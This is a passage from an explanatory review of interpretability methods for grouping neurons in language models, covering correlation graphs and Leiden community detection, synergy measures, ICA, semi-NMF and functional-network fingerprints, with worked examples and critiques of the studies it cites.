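r₁₂ given 3 = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √( (1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²) )

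Here r₁₃r₂₃ is 0.8, the same as r₁₂, so the partial correlation is zero. Within an MLP layer, all links come from shared input, so a strong link may mean that two neurons have the same function, or only that one kind of text activates both even though their functions differ.

### What the Leiden algorithm optimises

Leiden is a widely used algorithm for community detection. It searches for the division of the graph with the highest score, and the researcher chooses the score. One common choice is modularity, which compares the weight of the links inside each community with the weight expected if the same nodes formed their links at random. Fernando and Guitchounts use a different one, the constant Potts model, in a version that handles negative links. Each community contributes

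P − N − γ · n(n − 1)/2

where P is the total weight of the positive links inside it, N is the total size of the negative links inside it, n is the number of nodes and γ is a constant called the resolution. The last term is a charge of γ for every pair of nodes that share a community. A higher γ therefore produces smaller and denser communities.

The Leiden algorithm starts with each node in its own community. It moves nodes one at a time into neighbouring communities when this raises the score, then checks whether any community should be split into better-connected parts. It then treats each part as a single node and repeats the process until the score stops improving. Leiden guarantees that every community is connected, which its predecessor, Louvain, doesn't. Neither algorithm guarantees the best possible division, and two runs can produce different divisions.

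In the example, with γ at 0.001, the best division is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. Adding neuron 6 to the French group, {4, 5}, would bring in negative links with a total size of 1.89. An analysis that ignored the signs would use a different but also reasonable definition of a group, and would put neurons 4, 5 and 6 together because all three carry information about whether a text is French.

The threshold also affects the grouping. If we had kept the weak link of 0.20 between neurons 1 and 5, merging {1, 2, 3} with {4, 5} would add 0.20 to the score, and the penalty for the six new pairs would be only 0.006. Leiden would then return the recipe and French neurons as one community. At a γ of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.6 and the groups would stay separate. The number of groups depends partly on these settings, so a researcher should check which groups remain when the settings change.

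### Communities in trained and untrained models

Fernando and Guitchounts applied this procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. As units, they used the coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector to which each attention module and MLP layer adds its output. They recorded this vector at the last token of each text, before the attention module and before the MLP layer of every block. A model with 32 blocks therefore has 64 snapshots, each with its own graph. They found 6 to 87 communities per layer, excluding degenerate ones, and the communities changed gradually from layer to layer.

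Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether the communities were related to the computation by comparing them with each block's Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each input unit would change each output unit. The communities captured more of the variation in this table than random groups of the same sizes. But this was also true in all 32 layers of the untrained version of OLMo, which its developers released with its initial random weights, and the margin there was the widest of any model tested. Finding communities that fit the computation therefore isn't evidence that the model learned them. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that anyone who studies such graphs also report the result for an untrained network.

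Training did change the role of units on the boundaries between communities. They measured how widely a unit's links are spread with the participation coefficient,

pᵢ = 1 − Σ_c (kᵢ_c / kᵢ)²

where kᵢ is the total weight of the unit's links, ignoring signs, and kᵢ_c is the part that goes to community c. A unit with all its links in one community scores 0, and a unit with links divided equally between two scores 0.5. They then compared the tenth of units with the highest scores with the tenth with the lowest. In untrained OLMo, a small change to a boundary unit affected the block's output no more than a change to any other unit. After 471,000 training steps, it had a significantly larger effect in 14 of 32 layers, and after 1.41 million steps in 24. The difference was small, with a median of a quarter of a standard deviation. Llama showed it in 16 of 32 layers. In Gemma, only 4 of 42 layers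 showed it, and 13 showed the opposite.

### Predicting performance from the graph

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, built a separate graph for each text. They ran a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens through a model and correlated the activity of the units in one layer across the tokens. They then trained a small predictor, called a probe, to estimate from the whole correlation matrix how badly the model predicts the next token in that text, as measured by perplexity. They call this method graph probing. They built about 10,000 graphs for each model and used 80% for training and the rest for testing.

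The table below shows results for probes with one hidden layer. Each cell gives R², the share of variation the probe explains, first for a probe trained on the correlation graph and then for one trained on activations. The last two columns cover the release years of artworks and the locations of places mentioned in the text.

| Model | Perplexity | Year of artwork | Location of place |
|---|---|---|---|
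| GPT-2 | 0.91 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 0.65 / 0.57 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.89 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.32 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.70 / 0.64 |

The graph still predicted perplexity well after Zheng and colleagues removed 90% of the links. When they kept only the strongest 1%, R² stayed above 0.6. In larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, the highest R² from sparse graphs was 0.91.

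Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows that the way units vary together across a text predicts performance much better than the activation summary does. They conclude that the graph contains much richer information about performance than the activations do, but this can't be true of the full record of activations, because they computed the graph from it. The experiment compares two summaries of that record, and the graph is far longer, with about 295,000 distinct correlations for a layer of 768 units.

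They also looked for hubs, the units with the strongest links overall. Of the 50 strongest hubs in the average graph, nearly 40 were hubs for every text. Setting the top 1% of hubs in a middle layer to zero lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The drop ranged from 45% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 70% in the largest. Removing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the units with the highest activations lowered it less than removing the hubs did.

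The hubs clearly matter, but they are a poor candidate for a group that represents a concept, since they are hubs whatever the text is about. The whole graphs also differ little between subjects. When Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs for each of ten academic subjects, every pair of averages had a correlation above 0.9. The averages for mathematics, physics and engineering had correlations above 0.98 with each other and below 0.95 with law. A probe could still identify the subject more accurately from the graph than from activations. But the probe uses the whole matrix and does not divide the units into groups, and Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet established whether the graphs are modular.

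### Clustering neurons and texts together

In the worked example, we could label the groups only because we knew which texts were recipes. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sort the texts and neurons at the same time, so each group of neurons comes with the texts that activate it. They call each group of neurons and its texts a module. They use hidden MLP neurons from all the layers of a model, so a group can span layers.

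For each neuron and text, they average the size of the activation over the tokens, then standardise each neuron across the texts. A high value means that the text activates the neuron more than other texts do. The method assigns every neuron and every text to one of K modules so as to maximise the product of two quantities:

- the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module
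- the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where the size is the number of neurons times the number of texts

The second quantity falls sharply if any module is tiny. Without it, the search could return one huge module and several trivial ones. The algorithm, IterD, starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest product, then does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

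In the example, the four recipes and neurons 1, 2 and 3 would make a good module, with an average standardised activation of 0.93. But the French recipes also activate neurons 4 and 5, and the method must put each text in only one module. Yu and colleagues imposed this restriction to keep the problem simple, and suggest looking afterwards for other modules that a text or neuron belongs to.

Yu and colleagues ran the method on three Qwen2.5 models with 8,400 texts, 1,200 from each of seven categories such as coding, translation and ethics. They did not give the algorithm the categories. To check the modules, they trained a linear classifier to predict a text's category from how strongly the text activated each module. On 1,400 texts held back for testing, ten modules of the 7-billion-parameter model gave 75.4% accuracy, and fifteen gave 82.4%. The best of five standard clustering methods reached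 73.4% and 79.1%, respectively. Guessing would give about 14%.

IterD also beat the other methods on the product it maximises, which is unsurprising because the others don't try to maximise it. Its two or three points of extra accuracy are better evidence in its favour, though such a small gap also shows that simpler methods find most of the same information. The comparison didn't include a random grouping of neurons, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on finding good groups.

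Yu and colleagues named the modules by giving a language model the texts that most activated each one and asking what those texts had in common. With ten modules, one was "Algorithmic Programming", which split into more specialised modules when there were twenty, including one for analysing and debugging code. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the neurons in a module for direct queries were most numerous in the first layers, and those for algorithmic programming around layer 23. The labels are plausible, but they describe the texts rather than what the neurons do. Yu and colleagues did not ablate a module to see whether the model lost the matching ability.

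### Why correlation graphs look clustered

Correlation is partly transitive, in that two neurons that both correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. If we treat each neuron's standardised activations as a vector, the correlation between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A correlation of 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees. If neurons 1 and 2 are each 26 degrees from neuron 3, they are at most 52 degrees from each other, so their correlation is at least 0.62. A graph that links neurons whose correlation is above 0.6 must therefore link neurons 1 and 2 as well, which completes a triangle. Weaker correlations don't guarantee a triangle, but they make one more likely.

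Researchers often measure how clustered a graph is by the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. In a random graph, two neighbours of a node are no more likely to be linked than any other two nodes. Andrew Zalesky and colleagues showed in 2012, using brain networks, that correlation graphs are more clustered than random graphs simply because correlation tends to be transitive, meaning that two nodes that both correlate strongly with a third tend to correlate with each other. The usual control shuffles the links while keeping the number at each node, which breaks up this clustering and makes an ordinary correlation graph look specially organised. Zalesky and colleagues recommended comparing it with graphs that have the same built-in transitivity.

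Partial correlations are not a simple remedy. Zalesky and colleagues found that graphs of partial correlations are less clustered than random graphs, so these graphs need their own control. Adjusting for all the other units at once also requires more observations than units. Fernando and Guitchounts had 1,000 texts for 4,096 units, which is too few texts to compute such partial correlations without further assumptions.

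A clustered graph is hard to interpret. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) trained networks with ten hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits. Each layer had 784 units, one for each pixel of the 28-by-28 image. They linked units whose activations correlated over 1,000 test images. In an ordinary network, the graph was about six times as clustered as a random graph. But only 2% of the pairs with a correlation above 0.5 were within two pixels of each other, about as many as expected by chance.

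Neurons in an ordinary MLP layer have no positions, so the missing geometry is expected. Cohen and Gilmore also trained networks with an extra rule, modelled on Conway's Game of Life, in which the part of the input around a unit's position regulates the unit. The share of strongly correlated pairs within two pixels rose to 68–70%, and a drawing of the graph based only on its links recovered the layout of the image. A simple blur had a similar effect, so the layout comes from local regulation, not the particular rule. A correlation graph can therefore reveal real organisation, but the clustering in the ordinary network doesn't show whether it has modules, since transitivity alone produces some clustering.

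### Joint dependence and synergy

A graph of pairwise links can also miss a group entirely. Suppose neuron A is active when a review contains "not", neuron B when its adjective is negative, and neuron C when the review is unfavourable:

| Review | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| not good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C is active when exactly one of A and B is active, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). If the four reviews are equally common, every pair of neurons has a correlation of zero. For example, C is active half the time whether or not A is active. The correlation graph therefore has no links, even though any two of the neurons determine the third.

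Information theory has a name for this kind of dependence. Mutual information, written I and measured in bits, is the amount that one variable reveals about another. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a way to divide the information that two sources give about a target into four parts:

I(A and B; C) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

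Redundancy is the information that either source provides alone, and synergy is the information that the sources provide only in combination. In the XOR example, A and B together provide one bit about C but neither provides any alone, so the whole bit is synergy. If A and B were both copies of C, the bit would be redundancy, and correlation graphs are good at finding such copies.

The equation doesn't determine the four parts, so researchers have to add a definition. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(A; C) and I(B; C), but it can give odd results. Suppose A and B are independent tosses of a fair coin and the target C is the pair of outcomes. Each toss provides one bit about C, and together they provide two. The definition counts one bit as redundancy and one as synergy, even though the tosses share no information and each can be read without the other. Riedl and Rosas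 warn that the definition may not suit variables that don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used this approach to look for synergy in language models. Their units were attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention module) rather than neurons, and in one model, experts (large alternative blocks, only some of which the model uses on each token). Each model generated 100 tokens in response to each prompt, and they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For every pair of heads, they then measured how much synergy and redundancy in the current state carried over to the next.

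Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic interactions, and heads in the early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. The pattern appeared in the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In Pythia-1B, it was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. The graph of redundant interactions was more modular than the graph of synergistic ones, so a search for communities may favour the redundant parts of a model.

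Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the synergistic heads matter for performance. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads did the least harm. When they trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model by reinforcement learning, the more synergistic half gave better results than a random half or the redundant half. With supervised training, it made no difference which half they chose. But the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random ones came from the whole model, so the harm from the noise might depend on a head's layer and not on its synergy.

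*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in attention heads of Qwen3-8B-Base, with a synergistic middle from layer 11 to layer 23. The paper is weak as independent confirmation because its abstract shares much of its wording with that of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, whom it doesn't cite. It also reports a performance loss of "up to 400 percent" after ablation, which can't refer to accuracy.

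Both studies use the definition of redundancy that gives the odd result for coin tosses, and it causes a similar problem here. Suppose two heads are unrelated, but each carries one random bit unchanged from one token to the next. Zhang and colleagues' formulas would assign this pair two bits of lasting synergy and no lasting redundancy. Some of the synergy in the middle layers may therefore come from heads that are simply independent.

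As Riedl and Rosas note, the method also covers only pairs of heads, so it would miss a dependence that appears only among three or more. Searching for such dependence among hidden neurons would be a much larger task, because a model with 36,864 hidden neurons has about 8 trillion possible triples.

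## Separating mixed signals into overlapping groups

Community detection puts each neuron in a single group, but polysemantic neurons take part in several. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because one voxel can carry signals from more than one functional network. Many use independent component analysis (ICA), which treats each recording as a mixture and tries to recover the original signals. In a neural network, ICA lets a neuron belong to every group whose signal it carries.

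### A shared signal that correlation misses

Suppose that a signal a is 1 on French texts and −1 on English ones, and that b is 1 on recipes and −1 on everything else. All four combinations are equally common, so a and b are independent. Unit 1 outputs (a + b)/√2 and unit 2 outputs (a − b)/√2:

| Text | a | b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| French news | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
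| English recipe | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| English news | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Both signals average zero, so the covariance of the two units is the average of their product. Writing E for the average, this is

E[(a + b)(a − b)]/2 = (E[a²] − E[b²])/2

The terms in ab cancel and the two signals have equal variance, so the covariance is zero. A correlation graph therefore has no link between the units, even though each unit carries both signals. If the variances were v_a and v_b, the correlation would be (v_a − v_b)/(v_a + v_b), which is 1/3 when v_a is twice v_b. The correlation depends on the imbalance between the signals and is a poor measure of how much the units share.

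The units are still dependent. Whenever unit 1 is at 0, unit 2 is at 1.41 or −1.41, and vice versa. ICA uses this kind of dependence.

### How ICA recovers the sources

ICA assumes that the recordings are weighted sums of hidden sources:

X = AS

X has one row per unit and one column per token. S has one row per source, which gives that source's strength on every token. A is the mixing matrix, and its column k lists how much source k contributes to each unit. The researcher knows only X and has to find both A and S.

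The solution works because a sum of independent signals is usually closer to a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, than the signals themselves are. One way to measure this is to scale a signal to variance 1 and average its fourth power, which gives 3 for a Gaussian. In the example, a and b both give 1, while units 1 and 2 both give 2. Searching for the combinations of units whose average is furthest from 3 therefore recovers a and b. If a and b were Gaussian, every combination would give 3 and the two units would be independent, so no method could recover the signals from the activations alone.

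FastICA, the most common algorithm, works as follows:

1. Subtract each unit's average.
2. Whiten the data, which means turning it into coordinates z that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If V holds the eigenvectors of the units' covariance matrix and E its eigenvalues, then z = E^(−1/2) Vᵀx. Researchers usually keep only the K coordinates with the largest eigenvalues, which sets the number of sources.
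3. Choose a direction w of length 1 and replace it with E[z g(w·z)] − E[g′(w·z)] w, where E[ ] is again an average over tokens, g is a curved function such as tanh and g′ is its slope. Rescale the result to length 1 and repeat until w stops changing.
4. Find the other directions in the same way, keeping them all at right angles, and collect them as the rows of a matrix W.
5. Compute the sources as WZ, where Z holds the whitened data, and the mixing matrix as A = V E^(1/2) W⁻¹.

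After whitening, we only need to find a rotation. We can't find it from correlations, because uncorrelated data with equal variances stay uncorrelated however we rotate them. The data in the example are already white.

The update in step 3 is easiest to follow with g(u) = u³. If w mixes a and b with weights 0.8 and 0.6, the update cubes both weights. Rescaling gives 0.92 and 0.39, the next round gives 0.997 and 0.075, and after one more round almost nothing of b is left. The sign also flips each time, but the sign of a source is arbitrary. The update also multiplies each weight by the source's distance from the Gaussian value of 3, so a Gaussian source drops out.

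To turn the result into groups, the researcher applies a threshold to A and keeps the units with large entries for each source. In the example, both units belong to both groups. The threshold discards some information, such as the negative sign with which unit 2 carries b.

### Independence over tokens or over units

The version above makes the sources independent over tokens, so knowing that a text is French doesn't help predict whether it is a recipe. Neuroscientists call this temporal ICA. They more often use spatial ICA, which swaps the roles of rows and columns and makes the maps independent over voxels, so knowing how strongly a voxel belongs to one network doesn't help predict how strongly it belongs to another. One reason they prefer spatial ICA is that a scan can contain 200,000 voxels but only a few hundred time points.

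Language models don't have this shortage, because a researcher can always run more text through them. But neither independence assumption fits them perfectly. Concepts in text often occur together, as recipes and ingredients do, which violates independence over tokens. Independence over units would fail if related concepts share neurons.

The two papers that apply ICA to language models appear to make different choices. In the earlier paper, Liu, Gao and colleagues threshold the mixing matrix, which by their equations implies independence over tokens. This reading is uncertain because they describe the networks as rows of that matrix, while the equations would put them in the columns. In the later paper on fingerprints, Liu, Ning and colleagues explicitly use a spatial method, CanICA, which was developed for brain scans of several people.

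### Functional networks in GPT-2, Qwen and ChatGLM

Liu, Gao and colleagues studied GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base, using news articles, Wikipedia text, mathematics problems and code. They treated MLP output coordinates, rather than hidden neurons, as units. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these units, 768 in each of its 12 layers.

They first stacked 100 samples from each dataset and used ICA to obtain ten group networks, or templates. They then decomposed another 100 samples individually and counted how many of the resulting networks resembled each template. Their measure of resemblance was the number of units in both networks divided by the number in either, and anything above 0.2 counted as a match. Two networks of 30 units reach 0.2 when they share ten. Liu, Gao and colleagues chose this cutoff because networks above it look reasonably similar to the eye. Adding up the matches over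 all ten templates gives:

| Model | News | Wikipedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-base | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

The 100 code samples gave ten networks each, or 1,000 in total, so some GPT-2 networks must have matched more than one template. In Qwen, one template recurred in all four kinds of text, with 55 to 73 matches in each, and two others recurred almost only in code. These two are the best evidence in the study that a network can be specific to one kind of input.

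ChatGLM3 had almost no matches. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text can't capture the same detail as the templates. They did not test this with longer texts or more components. The matches in GPT-2 are also hard to interpret without a comparison to an untrained model.

### Masking the networks, or everything else

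The next experiment masked the networks, setting their units to zero. GPT-2, fine-tuned to sort AG News articles into four topics, had an accuracy of 0.861 before masking. Masking all ten networks, which together contain less than 2% of the units, lowered it to 0.556. Masking a random 15% of the units instead lowered it only to 0.849. On SST-2, a test of whether a film review is positive or negative, masking the networks lowered accuracy from 0.916 to 0.544, little better than guessing.

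A few networks accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. Masking one network of 36 units lowered accuracy on AG News to 0.575, almost as low as masking all ten. Masking any one of three others, with 15 to 55 units each, lowered it to between 0.66 and 0.70. Accuracy stayed above 0.83 when any one of the remaining six was masked, including the largest, which has 72 units. The sizes of the ten networks add up to 366, which would be 4% of the units if none belonged to more than one network. The networks cover less than 2%, so at least half of the 366 must be repeat counts of units that belong to several networks.

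Liu, Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the units in the networks and masking all the others. They increased the number of networks in steps from 10 to 512. The results for GPT-2 on AG News were:

| Networks | Units kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 0.685 |
| 64 | 394 | 0.704 |
| 128 | 830 | 0.846 |
| 256 | 1,281 | 0.860 |
| 512 | 1,606 | 0.861 |

With 830 units, or 9% of the total, the model performed nearly as well as before. Liu, Gao and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the units are enough for acceptable performance. The share varies between tasks, and GPT-2's best result on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, used 34%. The paper reports no control that keeps the same number of randomly chosen units, so it is unclear how much choosing units by ICA helps. The attention modules and the residual stream also remained intact,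 and they may account for much of the performance.

Some of the apparent recoveries mean little. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatically acceptable, both Qwen and ChatGLM3 scored exactly 0.6913 with 64, 128, 256 and 512 networks. This is the score a model gets by calling every sentence acceptable. Qwen also scored 0.6913 before any masking, so its CoLA score is not evidence that masking preserved its knowledge of grammar.

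### General breakdown and outlier units

When Liu, Gao and colleagues masked ten networks in Qwen, its scores fell to exactly 0 on five of seven benchmarks, including the sentiment benchmark SST-2. A model that could no longer judge sentiment but still answered "positive" or "negative" would be correct about half the time, so a score of 0 implies that Qwen had stopped giving usable answers. Examples from ChatGLM3 support this interpretation. With one network masked, the model repeated "12,000,000" instead of summarising an article, and with others masked it produced a mixture of English and Chinese fragments. But it still wrote a mostly accurate summary with its largest network, of 4,016 units, masked.

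A few units with extremely large activations might explain the breakdown. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates of the residual stream that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical value at one token position and hardly change with the input. Earlier work reviewed in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2's next-to-last layer. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that in the larger GPT-2 Medium, the same coordinates are outliers at every token position, most extremely at the first. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller relative of the model that Liu, Gao and colleagues used. MLP layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so a layer that helps to create such a value must have a very large output at the same coordinate.

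ICA would easily pick out such a coordinate. Liu, Gao and colleagues describe centring the units but not dividing each by its standard deviation, and the entries of A keep the original scale. If one unit has 100 times the standard deviation of another and both correlate equally with a source, its entry is 100 times as large and more likely to pass the threshold. A spike at a single token is also far from Gaussian. In a text of 500 tokens, its average fourth power would be about 500 after scaling to unit variance, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

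Outliers might even explain why the matches to the templates disappeared in ChatGLM3. Two networks of 15 units, a size found in GPT-2, have an overlap of 0.2 if they share five units. The ChatGLM3 networks in the summarising example average about 2,500 units, and two of that size would need to share more than 800 to reach the same overlap. A few outliers present in every text could produce many matches in GPT-2 and almost none in ChatGLM3.

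Other studies have removed outliers directly. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that setting them to zero badly harmed some models and hardly affected others. *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs* reports that altering a handful of neurons can severely impair a model's language abilities. *Less is MoE* (2026) masked 12 hidden neurons with unusually large activations in Qwen1.5-MoE. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems that require written solutions, fell from 35.9% to 0.8%, but the model kept most of its performance on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. A few outliers may be needed to write a long answer but not to choose between options, so even damage limited to some tasks is weak evidence that a group represents a concept.

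The keep-only experiment gives a further hint that a few units may be needed for the model to run normally at all. GPT-2 did better on AG News with only 86 of its MLP units kept (0.685) than with only its ten networks removed (0.556). In Qwen, accuracy on the same task was 0.006 with 7,423 units kept and 0.728 with 10,274. The random control doesn't rule out this explanation, because a random 15% of the units would include none of any three particular units 61% of the time.

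This explanation remains untested. Masking six of the ten GPT-2 networks did little harm, so either they contain no important outliers or the model can work without those outliers. A direct test would standardise every unit before running ICA, leave out the first token, and check whether masking only the known outliers causes the same damage. Replacing units with their average value instead of zero would also help by preserving any constant signal that later layers rely on.

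In the abstract of their January 2026 revision, Liu and colleagues also report that amplifying the units in some networks improved the model's performance, either overall or on specific tasks. An improvement would be harder to dismiss as general breakdown, especially if amplifying equally large outliers from outside the network didn't produce it.

### Building features from groups of neurons

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) also describes activations as sums of overlapping parts, but it requires all values to be non-negative instead of requiring the parts to be independent. One part therefore can't cancel another. NMF became well known in 1999, when Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung used it to divide pictures of faces into parts such as eyes and noses.

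Neural network activations can be negative, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that shifting them to fit ordinary NMF may distort their structure. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use a relaxed version called semi-NMF. Unlike Liu, Gao and colleagues, they apply it to the hidden neurons of an MLP layer. With one row of X per neuron and one column per token, they look for

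X ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y at least 0

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted combination of neurons, and each column of Y gives the amount of each feature in a token. Suppose a date activates neurons P and Q at 2 each, and the name of a river activates P at 2 and R at 3. On a token with one unit of each feature, P, Q and R have activations of 4, 2 and 3. The factorisation can separate the two features even though both include P.

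The algorithm minimises the sum of the squared differences between X and ZY. It alternates between two steps:

1. With Y fixed, compute Z = XYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹. This is ordinary least squares with a small constant λ to keep the calculation stable.
2. With Z fixed, multiply each entry of Y by a positive factor that reduces the error. The factor is √((P₁ + N₂Y)/(N₁ + P₂Y)), where P₁ and N₁ hold the sizes of the positive and negative entries of ZᵀX, and P₂ and N₂ do the same for ZᵀZ. The division and square root apply to each entry separately.

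Y stays non-negative because it starts that way and the factors can't change its sign. To keep the groups small, Shafran and colleagues retain only the 1% of entries in each column of Z with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero at every training step. In GPT-2 Small, this leaves about 30 of a layer's 3,072 neurons in each feature. They call 1% the best setting, although keeping 10% gave better detection scores in two of the layers they tested in Llama 3.1 8B.

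A feature found this way comes with a list of its neurons, and Y shows which tokens the feature helps to explain. Multiplying the feature by the output matrix W₂ gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore trace what activates a group and what it contributes to later layers.

### Detecting concepts and steering text

Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and ran detection tests on GPT-2 Small. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini described what the texts that activated it most strongly had in common, then wrote five new sentences containing that concept and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the semi-NMF features responded more to the sentences with the concept than to the neutral ones. The semi-NMF features did about as well as or better than the large public autoencoders Gemma Scope and Llama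 Scope, and outperformed autoencoders of the same size trained on the same data.

In the steering test, the researchers gave the model the words "I think that" and amplified one feature while it continued the sentence. They tried seven strengths in both positive and negative directions, with eight continuations each, and GPT-4o-mini rated the results for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept. Semi-NMF outperformed the autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat steering with the difference between the average activations for two sets of sentences, a method that, unlike semi-NMF, starts from labelled examples.

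Steering still worked only modestly. Semi-NMF averaged between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2 on the combined rating for concept and fluency in the Llama layers with reported figures. The researchers used 100 features in this test and fewer than 500 in all their experiments, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that large-scale comparisons with autoencoders remain limited. They did not run ICA, citing earlier work in which it steered models less well than autoencoders did. Three ways of choosing the starting matrices gave similar scores, but this does not show that they produced the same groups of neurons.

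Shafran and colleagues' experiment with days of the week provides better evidence that groups overlap. The features for Monday to Sunday shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. The researchers amplified the core and the separate parts in GPT-2 Large, then measured the change in the score (logit) that the model gives to each day as the next word. Four of the days are shown here:

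| Neurons amplified | Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all days | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Only in Monday's feature | 2.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Only in Thursday's feature | −0.9 | 4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Only in Sunday's feature | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 2.6 |

The shared neurons promote every day, while the others mostly promote one day and suppress the rest. One small exception is that Saturday's own neurons also raise Sunday's score by 0.7. Community detection would have to put the shared neurons with one day or treat all seven days as a single group.

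Shafran and colleagues also applied semi-NMF repeatedly, factorising the features themselves into a smaller number of broader ones. In GPT-2 Small, features for single days merged into features for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days in general. The researchers had chosen only texts about units of time for this experiment, but they had not specified the groups.

### Functional networks as fingerprints

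Functional networks can also be useful to someone who doesn't know what they represent. Liu, Ning and colleagues use them to test whether one language model derives from another, for example when a company presents a copied model as its own work. The copy's functional networks should respond to text much as the original's do, even after someone has added layers or trained the copy further.

The Functional Network Fingerprint method runs the same ten Wikipedia samples through both models and extracts 64 networks from each model's block outputs. It then averages the activations of each network's units at every token, which gives one time course per network. It computes the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the rank order of the values, between every network in one model and every network in the other. It averages these correlations over the ten samples and takes the highest of the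 4,096 averages as the score.

The table compares some of the scores with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similar two models' internal representations are:

| Models compared | Fingerprint | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B, a LLaMA2 derivative trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Vicuna-7B and a version with half its parameters removed | 0.68 | 0.00 |
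| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B, which reuses its weights in a deeper model | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which are unrelated | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B, trained separately with the same architecture | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The fingerprint separates related and unrelated models better than CKA does in these examples. Reordering a model's neurons left its score above 0.99. But the margin is narrow. Unrelated pairs scored up to 0.38, while the two related Qwen models scored only 0.46, below the 0.5 that Liu, Ning and colleagues treat as strong. They tested just seven unrelated pairs, and taking the highest of 4,096 correlations makes some resemblance likely by chance. Testing more unrelated models would show how high chance scores can go.

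Models from different families often divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, but the published algorithm has no step for aligning the two time courses. A high score also doesn't necessarily indicate copying. The 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models have weight matrices of different sizes, so their similarity may come from shared training data.

Some networks keep nearly the same time course after a model has trained on hundreds of billions more tokens. This is useful for the search for concepts because it suggests that ICA can find something stable in a model. The stable part could still be a few inherited outlier coordinates, because the score requires only one matching pair of networks and doesn't depend on what either network represents.

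## Grouping learned features, and the dispute over the right unit

ICA and semi-NMF build groups from neurons that each have multiple meanings. Many interpretability researchers instead train a second model to rewrite the activations in terms of learned features, then look for groups among those features. This approach rests on a theory about why neurons have multiple meanings, and in late 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are better units than the theory implies.

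### Superposition

According to the theory of superposition, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. Researchers call such concepts features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely.

Suppose two units have to represent three features, and the network gives them directions 120 degrees apart:

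| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
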